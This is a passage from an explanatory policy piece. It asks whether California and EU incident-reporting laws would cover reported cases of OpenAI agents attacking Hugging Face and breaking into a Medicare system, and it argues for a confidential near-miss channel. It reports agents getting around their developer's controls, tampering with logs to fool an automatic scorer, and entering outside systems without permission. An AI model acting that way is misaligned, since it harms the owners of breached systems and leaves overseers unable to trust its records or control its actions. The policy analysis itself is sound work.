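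In California, only the category for deception could apply to the Hugging Face attack, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but Wijk and colleagues found that they tampered with logs to fool an automatic scorer and seldom tried to deceive people. Under the European code, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day limit counted from July 20 would have ended on July 25. The Act regulates models on the EU market, so it may not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

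The Medicare break-in probably fell below both thresholds, because the agent injured nobody and apparently saw no patient records. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have passed by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The report would have gone to an office in California. Neither law requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its agent has entered. According to Information Age, the incident strengthened the Australian government's case for its own AI safety law in 2027.

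The thresholds also exclude most near misses, which SRE teams study because they can learn from them with little harm done. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report its June 27 alarm, although it came two weeks before the attack and involved the same test. Requiring a report on every such alarm would overwhelm regulators and encourage companies to record fewer of them. A confidential channel like the one for pilots would suit these cases better, with mandatory reports for any agent that enters an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage.
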